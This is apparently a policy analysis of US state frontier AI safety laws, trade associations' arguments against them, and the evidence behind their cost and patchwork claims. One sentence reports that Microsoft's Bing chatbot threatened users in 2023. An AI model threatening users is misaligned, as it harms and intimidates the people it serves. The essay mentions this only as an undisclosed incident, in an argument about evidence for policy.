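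### Regulatory capture and the demand for more evidence

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogues how this works in AI. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. They combined these with research on tobacco, oil and drug companies to identify 27 mechanisms in five groups. The mechanisms include lobbying, officials moving between government and company jobs, company funding of research, and governments repeating the industry's framing of an issue.

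The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection of articles they had gathered on capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories, sampled from search results for three periods around the global AI summits held between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people coded each article separately and resolved disagreements by discussion.

They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none. In 49 articles they also found a narrative that, in their view, served to justify capture. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15, appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness in 12. Seven articles contained the claim that rules are unclear or fragmented, which combines the vagueness and patchwork arguments. Rarer narratives were that lawmakers should wait for the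 technology to mature and that regulation limits freedoms. These narratives overlap considerably with the associations' arguments, and the innovation argument ranked first in both the articles and the ten filings.

The study cannot show that any of these arguments is wrong. Birhane and colleagues coded press coverage, not filings, and included narratives whether or not they were true, so a company's accurate complaint that a rule slowed innovation would be counted the same way as a false one. They call their work descriptive and interpretive, and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Evidence of either would have to come from what regulators decided, which statistical studies of public comments try to trace.

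The numbers also depend on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the innovation narrative appeared in 24% and 13%, respectively. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage. The categories were also hard to apply. On the first pass, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Many of the instances have little to do with new legislation, since one large group covers companies that ignored or misread existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The sample stops in March 2025, before the final votes on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

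*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenges the "too early" argument by arguing that the evidence lawmakers are supposed to wait for is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. AI companies also pay for much of the research. A high standard of proof therefore favors doing nothing, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such a standard to delay regulation for years.

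To illustrate the likeness, Casper and colleagues printed three unlabeled quotations and asked readers to guess the speakers. One came from testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047. This comparison is the weakest part of their case, because people who ask for evidence sound alike whether or not they are right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

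Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process regulation limits how they do it, much as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule. For a process rule, it is a reason to act, because the rule produces the missing evidence. Without such a rule, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since a court might later see the documents.

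They proposed fifteen such measures and in February 2025 credited the United States with only one, a national AI institute. SB 53, which California enacted seven months later, covers at least four more for the developers it regulates: plans for reducing risk, reports on risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

This answers the "too early" argument better for some bills than for others. SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation. AB 1064's limits on children's chatbots are substantive, so its supporters need evidence of harm. The Illinois audit requirement is a process rule, but CCIA objected to it because there was a lack of qualified auditors, and a law can more easily make companies produce documents than increase the supply of auditors.

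Casper and colleagues also considered two objections that the industry might raise. To the objection that the paperwork is a burden, they replied that it is far less burdensome than substantive rules, and that the leading developers had already committed to even the most demanding measures on the list. To the objection that disclosure will lead to stricter laws, they replied that it might, but only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which they think is how evidence-based policy should work.

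### AI companies against their own associations

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken positions on four frontier AI bills. By the time of the Illinois bill, both companies disagreed with trade associations they belonged to.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Judged that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the harms | Opposed it | SIIA, CTA, the US Chamber, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice asked for a veto |
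| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Lobbied against it and came round late | CTA asked for a veto unless lawmakers changed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Expressed support when the governor signed it | Expressed support when the governor signed it | NetChoice asked for a veto |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported it in the legislature | Supported it in the legislature | NetChoice and CCIA asked for a veto; TechNet objected to the audits |

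Anthropic moved from lukewarm to active support. Fortune (2024) reported that the company told Newsom the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh" the harms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because the bill's precise tests might soon have gone out of date. SB 53 required disclosure instead. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, arguing, like Bores, that without a law developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. It still preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and it wanted California to require more detail about the tests that developers run. In Illinois, according to CNHI, Anthropic's requests were among those that shaped the amendments on who may carry out audits and what the audits must cover. NetChoice and CCIA fought the audit provision harder than any other.

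OpenAI's position changed more. In August 2024 it warned Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quoted his reply that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". A year later OpenAI was still warning Newsom about a patchwork of state rules. Gizmodo reported that the company backed SB 53 only once the bill was fairly certain to pass.

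After New York enacted a law close to California's, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the combination "a big step in the right direction", IAPP reported. OpenAI had complained about a patchwork of state laws, and its answer was for large states to copy one another. One New York industry group, Tech:NYC (2025), also welcomed the match with California's law.

The two companies first disagreed about liability. OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes and required them to have a public safety plan. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and preferred SB 3261, which, according to Fortune (2026), would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Both companies then supported SB 315, which includes audits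 and fines but neither liability rule.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements. In September 2026 it backed four more California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would set standards for AI auditors. The lack of such standards was NetChoice's main objection to the Illinois audits.

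The associations have a serious counterargument, that a large company may welcome a rule because its rivals are less able to afford it. In her veto request to Illinois's governor, Bos wrote that startups suffer from burdens that "large incumbents can more easily absorb". OpenAI had made the same point to Newsom in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." When OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 a year later, Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, used the same argument against it. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could become a regulatory "moat" around established developers. The costs are real, since OpenAI itself attributed "great cost and delays to frontier research" to its new safeguards.

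But the laws exempt most of the companies this objection is meant to protect. The heaviest duties in SB 53 and SB 315 fall only on large frontier developers, so the section Bos asked the governor to strike does not require a startup to hire an auditor. Anthropic gave the exemption for smaller companies as one of its reasons for supporting SB 53, and Amodei told KQED that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". Kimura's warning also depends on the requirements eventually reaching more companies. The laws could still protect established companies from competition, because a growing company takes on all the heavy duties at once when it crosses the threshold, just as it becomes a serious competitor.

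Kimura also thought that OpenAI could be seeking an advantage and still be right that stronger models need stronger protections. A company's motive for backing a rule is a poor test of the rule, as is an association's motive for opposing one. Anthropic's endorsement is more useful as evidence about the burden of complying with SB 53. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so it gave up little by supporting the law, but its practice also shows that a large developer can do most of what the law requires.

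## Do safety rules slow innovation, and at what cost?

Anthropic's practice is evidence of how much one law burdens one company. The associations make the much larger claim that state AI rules hold back the whole economy. In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that the federal government would save about $600 billion by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CFO Dive reported the estimate while members of Congress were considering attaching such an override to the annual defense bill. S&P Global (2025) repeated it as the saving from a ten-year pause on state rules. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cited the figure and pointed out that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

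### How CCIA reached $600 billion

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Wagener adds together two savings. The smaller one, $39 billion, is on professional services that the government buys from consultants, accountants and lawyers. At the 2024 rate of $126 billion a year, the government would spend about $1.3 trillion on these services over a decade. CCIA's own research center found that workers who use AI tools are 15% more productive on average, and Wagener assumes that uniform national rules would raise adoption at these firms by 20%. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He expects competition for contracts to make the firms pass the gain on through lower bids.

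Wagener gives no source for the 20%. The multiplication also works only if the share of workers using AI rises by 20 percentage points. If he meant that the number of users would grow by 20%, the gain depends on how many workers already use AI. If half do, the share rises by only 10 points, and the saving falls to about $20 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener took a GDP forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, and raised it by 0.15% in 2026 and by a little more each year, up to 1.5% in 2035. The extra output is $47 billion in the first year, $659 billion in the last and about $3.24 trillion in all. Federal taxes have historically taken 17.3% of GDP, and 17.3% of $3.24 trillion is $561 billion.

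The 1.5% comes from Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), a forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon estimated that 40% of GDP comes from work that AI could do, and that businesses would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, or about 9% of GDP. He assumed that AI would cut labor costs on this work by about 25% at first and 40% eventually, and that businesses would adopt it about as quickly as they adopted earlier technologies such as the personal computer. His formula, which has no term for regulation, gives an economy 1.5% larger in 2035 than it would be without AI.

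Wagener credits this entire gain to preemption. That would be right only if, without preemption, state laws kept AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. He claims only that they would slow adoption and push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window. If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in extra tax over the decade, or about $6 billion if they reduced it by a hundredth.

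CCIA offers no evidence for any particular share. It counts the AI laws that states passed in 2025 but does not use that number in its calculation. The estimate also does not match the bill now before Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, the House bill closest to a single national standard covers only developers that train the largest models, so it would leave most state AI laws in place.

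The baseline forecast is another problem. CBO (2026) expects generative AI to raise productivity in 2027 and 2028 under current law, meaning without a federal override of state rules, and CBO makes a similar assumption in its ten-year outlook. Adding AI's full effect to such a forecast counts part of that effect twice. Wagener used an earlier CBO forecast, so it is uncertain how much his figure double-counts.

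Arnon's group also made a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. That is less than the $561 billion CCIA expects from preemption alone. Timing accounts for some of the difference, because Wagener assumed GDP would rise in even steps from 2026, while Arnon expected the fastest gains in the early 2030s.

CCIA could defend its number better than it does. Wagener chose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect. By his account, Goldman Sachs expects AI to add $4.5 trillion a year to GDP by 2035, and his $659 billion is about 15% of that. Someone who trusts Goldman Sachs and thinks state laws would cost the country 15% of the gains from AI could arrive at roughly the same tax figure. Large gains are plausible. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario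 in which faster productivity growth cuts the 2035 deficit from 6.2% of GDP to 3.7%, a difference of about $1.1 trillion that year on the GDP forecast Wagener used. If AI turns out to be that valuable, even a short delay would be expensive. But this defense depends on state laws costing 15% of the gains, and CCIA has no evidence that they would.

### Why the estimate doubled in six months

In May 2025, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* had put the saving at up to $269 billion. Wagener used the same two-part method for both estimates but changed the inputs.

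| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption because of preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP per year | $120 billion every year | $47 billion in 2026, rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.24 trillion |
| Share collected in tax | 17% | 17.3% |
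| Extra tax | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | about $600 billion |

The saving on contracts fell because Wagener replaced a productivity figure from recent economics papers with a lower one from CCIA's research center. The tax figure nearly tripled because he let the economic gain accumulate from year to year. In May he started from a Goldman Sachs projection that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth. He converted that into $120 billion of extra output and counted the same amount in each of the ten years. But an economy that grows 0.4 points faster every year is about 4% larger after a decade, so the extra output should have risen each year. With that correction, the May method would have given about $1.5 trillion in tax. In November Wagener let the gain accumulate but started from a much lower forecast.

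The increase from $269 billion to $600 billion is unrelated to state laws, although Wagener mentions many more of them in the second article. In both versions he credits preemption for all of AI's growth.

### Job forecasts from Colorado and elsewhere

The most quoted job forecasts are about Colorado's SB 24-205, the law on discrimination in automated decisions. Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, ran a commercial model of regional economies under several assumptions about the law. The results for 2030 differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

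| Assumption | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| Employers spend up to 10% more on human-resources technology | 1,480 |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | about 40,000 |

The two smallest forecasts are based on a measured effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that after the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, weekly venture capital investment was at least 17% lower and the average deal raised 39.6% less money. To get 30,359 jobs, the institute applied roughly the same 40% to the growth of the whole technology sector, which produces a fifth of Colorado's GDP. A fall in the money that startups raise is much smaller than a fall in the growth of every technology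 company in the state, and the forecast is forty times larger as a result.

The institute's forecast of 40,000 lost jobs rests on an assumed 1% cost increase, not a measured one. The institute called 1% highly conservative and chose it partly to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do serious damage. It directly estimated the cost of only one duty, the rules on hiring and managing staff. That estimate, $50 million to $99 million across all the state's employers, produced a much smaller forecast of 1,480 lost jobs.

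Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber, then treated an assumption as a result. They wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado" and calculated that the same decline nationwide could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. The institute had assumed higher costs and, separately, calculated what a 1% loss of productivity would do to Colorado. It had not projected that loss. It took the 1% from a Florida report, which it described as resting "solely on an empirical assumption". Crenshaw and Richards also gave a lower figure of 92,000 jobs, from a scenario in which small businesses' investment in AI slows by 0.17%.

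Nobody will ever be able to check the Colorado forecasts, because the original law will never take effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original's start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The narrower statute starts on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. An opinion article in the Colorado Sun, *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), nevertheless blames the original law for a "tech-exodus". That is possible, since companies had two years to plan around a law they expected to bind them. But the article's figures, 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP, match the institute's forecast and are not a count of jobs that left.

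Estimates of the cost of complying with Virginia's HB 2094, another bill on automated decisions, also differ. In Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), Chamber of Progress put the cost at $290 million for all of Virginia's "AI stakeholders". National Law Review reported an industry estimate of nearly $30 million for developers alone, and this difference in scope may explain some of the gap. The App Association, which warns of heavy costs from differing state laws, is more careful than most and told S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

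### What compliance costs

Governments have published cost estimates for some AI rules, and these start from hours of work instead of percentages of GDP. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) goes through two of them.

One cost estimate covers California's privacy regulations, which include rules on automated decisions. Economists working for the state expected a business to spend 120 hours, or about $6,800, on its first risk assessment. The changes needed to notify customers of automated decisions and let them opt out would cost a business about $21,900 to $32,800. The whole package would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year, including $835 million for automated decisions and $207 million for risk assessments. Most of the rest was for cybersecurity.

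Crenshaw and Richards also wrote that the rules would cost a small business in California nearly $16,000 a year, a figure that includes the privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as the rules on AI. They warned that 29.2 million small businesses in other states would have to bear significant costs to sell nationwide, and gave the example of a coffee shop owner. The state's economists counted 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law, and few coffee shops are likely to be among them.

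Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the official numbers are too low. He calculated from the state's own figures that the automated-decision rules would cost between $18 billion and $28 billion over ten years. But those figures add up to at most $3.1 billion, with $835 million in the first year and no more than $250 million in each of the next nine. He also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take. Two gave first-year totals for a risk assessment at least three times the state's. Rinehart describes all of these estimates as "heroic", and the chatbots' figures are guesses, not measurements of what any business spends.

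His other example is the closest to a frontier safety law. Under an executive order from President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies training the most advanced models report to it every quarter. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The US Chamber, TechNet and CCIA objected that the real burden would be much heavier. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53's heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue. Even the top of the chief executive's range is less than 0.2% of that amount.

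The associations could be right about the 5,000 hours. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 official estimates of paperwork. Many depended on the personal judgment of staff, with little checking afterward. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, while another was too high by more than 12 million hours. An official estimate may therefore be wrong, but neither an association nor a rule's supporters can assume in which direction.

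Estimates for the EU's AI Act are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the Act, cites predictions that compliance will cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. A €400,000 bill could put a small company that sells one hiring tool out of business but would barely affect OpenAI.

None of these figures is for SB 53, which requires less of developers than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have set fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and requires less information in a developer's published reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

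Paperwork may not be the main cost of safety rules. The costs that OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face break-in came from new safeguards on its own work. A law that required such safeguards could slow a developer far more than a reporting duty does. Under SB 53, developers write their own plans, so how much the law slows research depends on what they promise, which gives them a reason to promise less.

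### What past regulation did, and what it can prove

The best evidence for the associations' position comes from the GDPR. The Common Sense Institute's summary of the research reports that after the law took effect, the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17% to 26% relative to the United States, and the money raised per deal by 34% to 40%. The comparison matters because a worldwide slump in investment would have hurt both places. Another study found that some mobile apps left the market and that new ones appeared at half the previous rate. These are measurements of what investors and developers did, and they support the claim that a broad rule can deter new companies.

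The GDPR studies are a better guide to some AI bills than to others. The GDPR applies to companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, so a startup has to pay for compliance before it has any income. Colorado's original law and California's rules on automated decisions also cover many ordinary businesses, but SB 53 puts its main duties on a few companies with very large revenues, which don't depend on early venture capital. The studies don't show whether the lost apps were worth having or what Europeans gained in privacy. The institute acknowledges that its Colorado analysis also mostly leaves out consumers.

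*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the choice between safety and innovation is a false one. Its main evidence is the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental standards push companies to invent cleaner processes that more than pay for the cost of complying. It cites a 2018 analysis in which Cohen and Tubb combined many studies and found that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity. Frontier laws are flexible in this sense because each developer writes its own plan. But a factory can measure whether a new process cuts its emissions, and no one can measure a model's danger as reliably.

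The paper offers less evidence about AI itself. Its "early data from AI-specific regulation" begins with a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth in digital assets, which are largely cryptocurrencies. The paper also cites a game-theory model of regulatory strategies in which minimal regulation never gives consumers the best outcome, but the model does not measure how any AI company responded to a rule.

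Surveys are also weak evidence for the industry's side. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state AI laws, and that a third said they would use less AI under rules like those in Colorado and California. But people often predict their own behavior badly, especially how they would respond to a law they have not read and that may not apply to them.

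SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer withholding a model from California since then would be better evidence of the law's cost than a developer leaving the state. If SB 53, like SB 1047, applies to any developer with Californian customers, a company that kept those customers would not escape the law by moving its headquarters, and would more likely be leaving because of taxes or rents. The evidence from a withheld model would be stronger if the developer released the same model elsewhere and named the law as its reason. Even then, the delay could mean that the law was working, because the developer may have held the model back to avoid a problem found in its risk assessment, which is the purpose of the assessment.

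If every developer stayed and kept releasing models, that would show SB 53 had not driven them out, but they might still have released more without it. Researchers studying the GDPR could compare Europe with America. SB 53 offers no good equivalent, because the leading American developers all sell in California, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold would be a fairer test, but there are too few of them for the result to mean much.

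The argument that safety rules raise costs and slow innovation is *partly borne out*. Complying with AI rules costs money, and broad rules that reach small companies can reduce investment in new companies. But the associations have not shown that the frontier laws already in force impose costs that are large for the companies that must comply. Their biggest numbers, the $600 billion and the 713,000 jobs, are not evidence of such costs.

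## Do state AI laws conflict with one another?

CCIA assumed in its $600 billion estimate that a patchwork of state laws holds AI back. The associations usually cite bill counts as evidence of the patchwork. For 2025, CCIA reported 1,134 AI bills introduced and 131 enacted, using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that Broadband Breakfast repeated in November 2026. A month before publishing the 131 figure, CCIA had told the White House that nearly 200 had passed.

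### What the bill count includes

About 88% of the 1,134 bills had not become law, so the total measures legislators' interest in AI rather than what companies have to do.

Many enacted laws don't bind AI companies. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, uses figures from New York University's Center on Tech Policy. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI. Twenty-two states barred people from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images without consent. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it, and three limited the use of a person's likeness or voice. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI in government and society, and fifteen funded research programs.

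These figures are numbers of states, and a state can pass several laws on one subject, so subtracting them from 107 gives only a rough estimate of how many laws remain. If each entry stands for one law, the five groups account for 73 of the 107. Thirty-one of those give work or money to public bodies and require nothing of private companies. Most of the others restrict the use of fake images, voices and advertisements. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant requirements for developers.

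The mix of laws may have changed in 2025, but California's SB 53 is the only comprehensive frontier safety law that the 131 can include. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, after CCIA had published its count, and Illinois followed in 2026. The patchwork argument depends on how many of the 131 laws bind private companies in some way, which could be anywhere from one to 131.

### Duplicate, different and contradictory duties

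Even a correct count would not show that the laws conflict. Two states may require the same thing, so a company can submit the same work to both. They may have different requirements that a company can meet together, often by following the stricter rule everywhere. Or obeying one law may mean breaking the other, which would force the company to make separate versions of its product or leave a state.

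The political advertising laws, for example, impose different duties, but none requires what another forbids. One state may allow an advertiser to run a fake video with a label, while another may ban it entirely or in the weeks before an election. The advertiser can obey both laws by checking where and when the advertisement runs, though this takes more effort with each additional state.

Contradictory duties are much harder to find. They would arise if, for example, one state ordered a developer to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret. A developer can obey all four of the state laws that NetChoice listed for Connecticut's governor, since they deal with different subjects. Even laws on the same subject can be compatible. Texas forbids companies from using AI to intentionally violate constitutional rights, while Colorado's original law required reasonable care against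 unintentional discrimination. Meeting Colorado's standard would not have broken Texas's rule.

CCIA, NetChoice and CTA repeated the argument in January 2026, when they joined 40 other organizations in a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories wrote that states had introduced "hundreds of AI-related bills" but did not name any state law. They also warned that "a small number of states risk effectively setting de facto national standards". These complaints are in tension, because if a few states in effect set the rules for the whole country, companies have one demanding standard to follow rather than fifty.

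The signatories could still object that people in other states never voted for a national standard made in Sacramento. That is a fair complaint about democracy, but a separate issue from whether state laws conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins give food labeling as a precedent for overriding a state law. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and within a month of that law taking effect, President Obama signed a federal law overriding it. They argue that Congress has reason to act against one state when its rule is unusual, has serious faults and is likely to spread. In September 2025, they thought Colorado's AI law arguably met the first two conditions but not the third. Colorado has since replaced it with a narrower statute.

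Small companies have a better complaint. The January letter's signatories argued that state rules fall hardest on startups. The frontier laws mostly exempt startups, but California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size, including startups and open-source projects, to post summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If a second state required its own form of summary, the paperwork would double for companies with few staff to do it. This supports the associations' concern about cost more than their concern about conflict.

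Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting rules "has not materialized", though they thought it still could. They thought the case for a national rule was strongest for the development of large AI models, because developers sell the same model everywhere. The next three frontier laws were therefore a good test of whether states would adopt different rules.

### The three frontier laws

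California, New York and Illinois ended up with laws that are much alike. The table follows the account in Davis Wright Tremaine, which covers the New York law as amended in 2026, with California's deadline and penalties from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
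| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting process and monthly updates |
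| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The most important similarity among the three states' laws is in their definitions. A company that is a large frontier developer in one state is a large frontier developer in all three, so it does not need to work out separately which laws apply to which of its models. The duty to publish a safety framework is also nearly identical, so one document can serve for every state.

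The three states' incident deadlines differ, but a developer can meet them all by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, as California and Illinois require. The developer must still send the report to a different agency in each state, and in Illinois to the attorney general as well. The audit is an extra duty, but the other two states don't forbid it.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to run one compliance program for all three states, built around the shortest deadline. Earlier, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI had released a voluntary governance framework written to fit all three states' requirements. Law firms sell compliance advice and have little reason to play down differences between laws, so Crowell & Moring's recommendation is good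 evidence that the duties fit together.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Skadden, calls the Illinois law part of "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are accurate, because the laws share a template and each new state has added something to it.

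Levi and colleagues also unintentionally provide some support for the associations' argument. They give New York's thresholds as more than $100 million in computing costs and 100 people harmed, which seem to come from the bill before lawmakers amended it. Crowell & Moring lists whistleblower protections among the duties in all three states, but Davis Wright Tremaine found none in New York. If specialist lawyers disagree about what one of only three laws contains, keeping track of state laws has some cost even when the laws are compatible. That cost is probably small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

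The states converged as legislators turned from liability to transparency after the controversy over SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the leading bills in California, New York and Michigan would all require developers to publish safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Since developers' practices are similar, laws that copy them tend to be similar too.

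But the states don't have to keep their laws aligned. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred some model releases outright, and the act matches California's law only because New York later changed it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, and any change by one state creates a new difference from the others. California, New York and Illinois all let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal standard without audits could therefore satisfy California and New York but leave the Illinois duties in place.

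Legislators in California and Illinois accept part of the patchwork argument, since both states stop their cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* takes a similar view of the whole country, praising the three states for agreeing on core elements and warning against "chaos at the state level". OpenAI presents this chaos as avoidable if states continue to copy one another.

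### From a moratorium to a federal standard

The associations prefer a remedy that does not depend on the states' cooperation. In 2025, Congress considered a broad one, a budget bill clause that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Large technology companies and their trade groups lobbied for it, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), a report for the progressive Center for American Progress.

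Republicans put the clause in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the procedure is meant for budget matters, and the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then tied the ban to federal broadband grants. The bill added $500 million to that program, but Alvarez argues that the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion at risk for states that kept their AI laws. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who soon turned against it. She said that until Congress passed laws to protect children and privacy online, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

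Hung reads the vote as a clear rejection of a ten-year freeze. Alvarez, who opposes preemption of this kind, thinks the clause failed because of how its supporters drafted it, not because almost every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws. Her reading is more persuasive because it goes against her own side's interest and because Republican leaders were trying again within five months. The clause also had the unusual weakness of removing state rules without putting any federal rule in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically supplied a replacement when it overrode state law, and that the Supreme Court requires Congress to regulate private conduct itself if it wants to bar states from a field.

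Alvarez also criticizes the moratorium on grounds that the associations use against state bills. Its definitions of an AI system were so broad that they could have covered almost any computer program. It would also have blocked laws that "limit" AI while sparing those that "facilitate" it, and courts would have struggled to tell the two apart. She adds that technology companies helped create the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills that would have set one national standard. That may weaken the companies' standing to complain, but it doesn't change whether a rule costs too much.

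By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another bill to which they could attach an override of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When Congress did not pass one, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money that does not go toward building networks.

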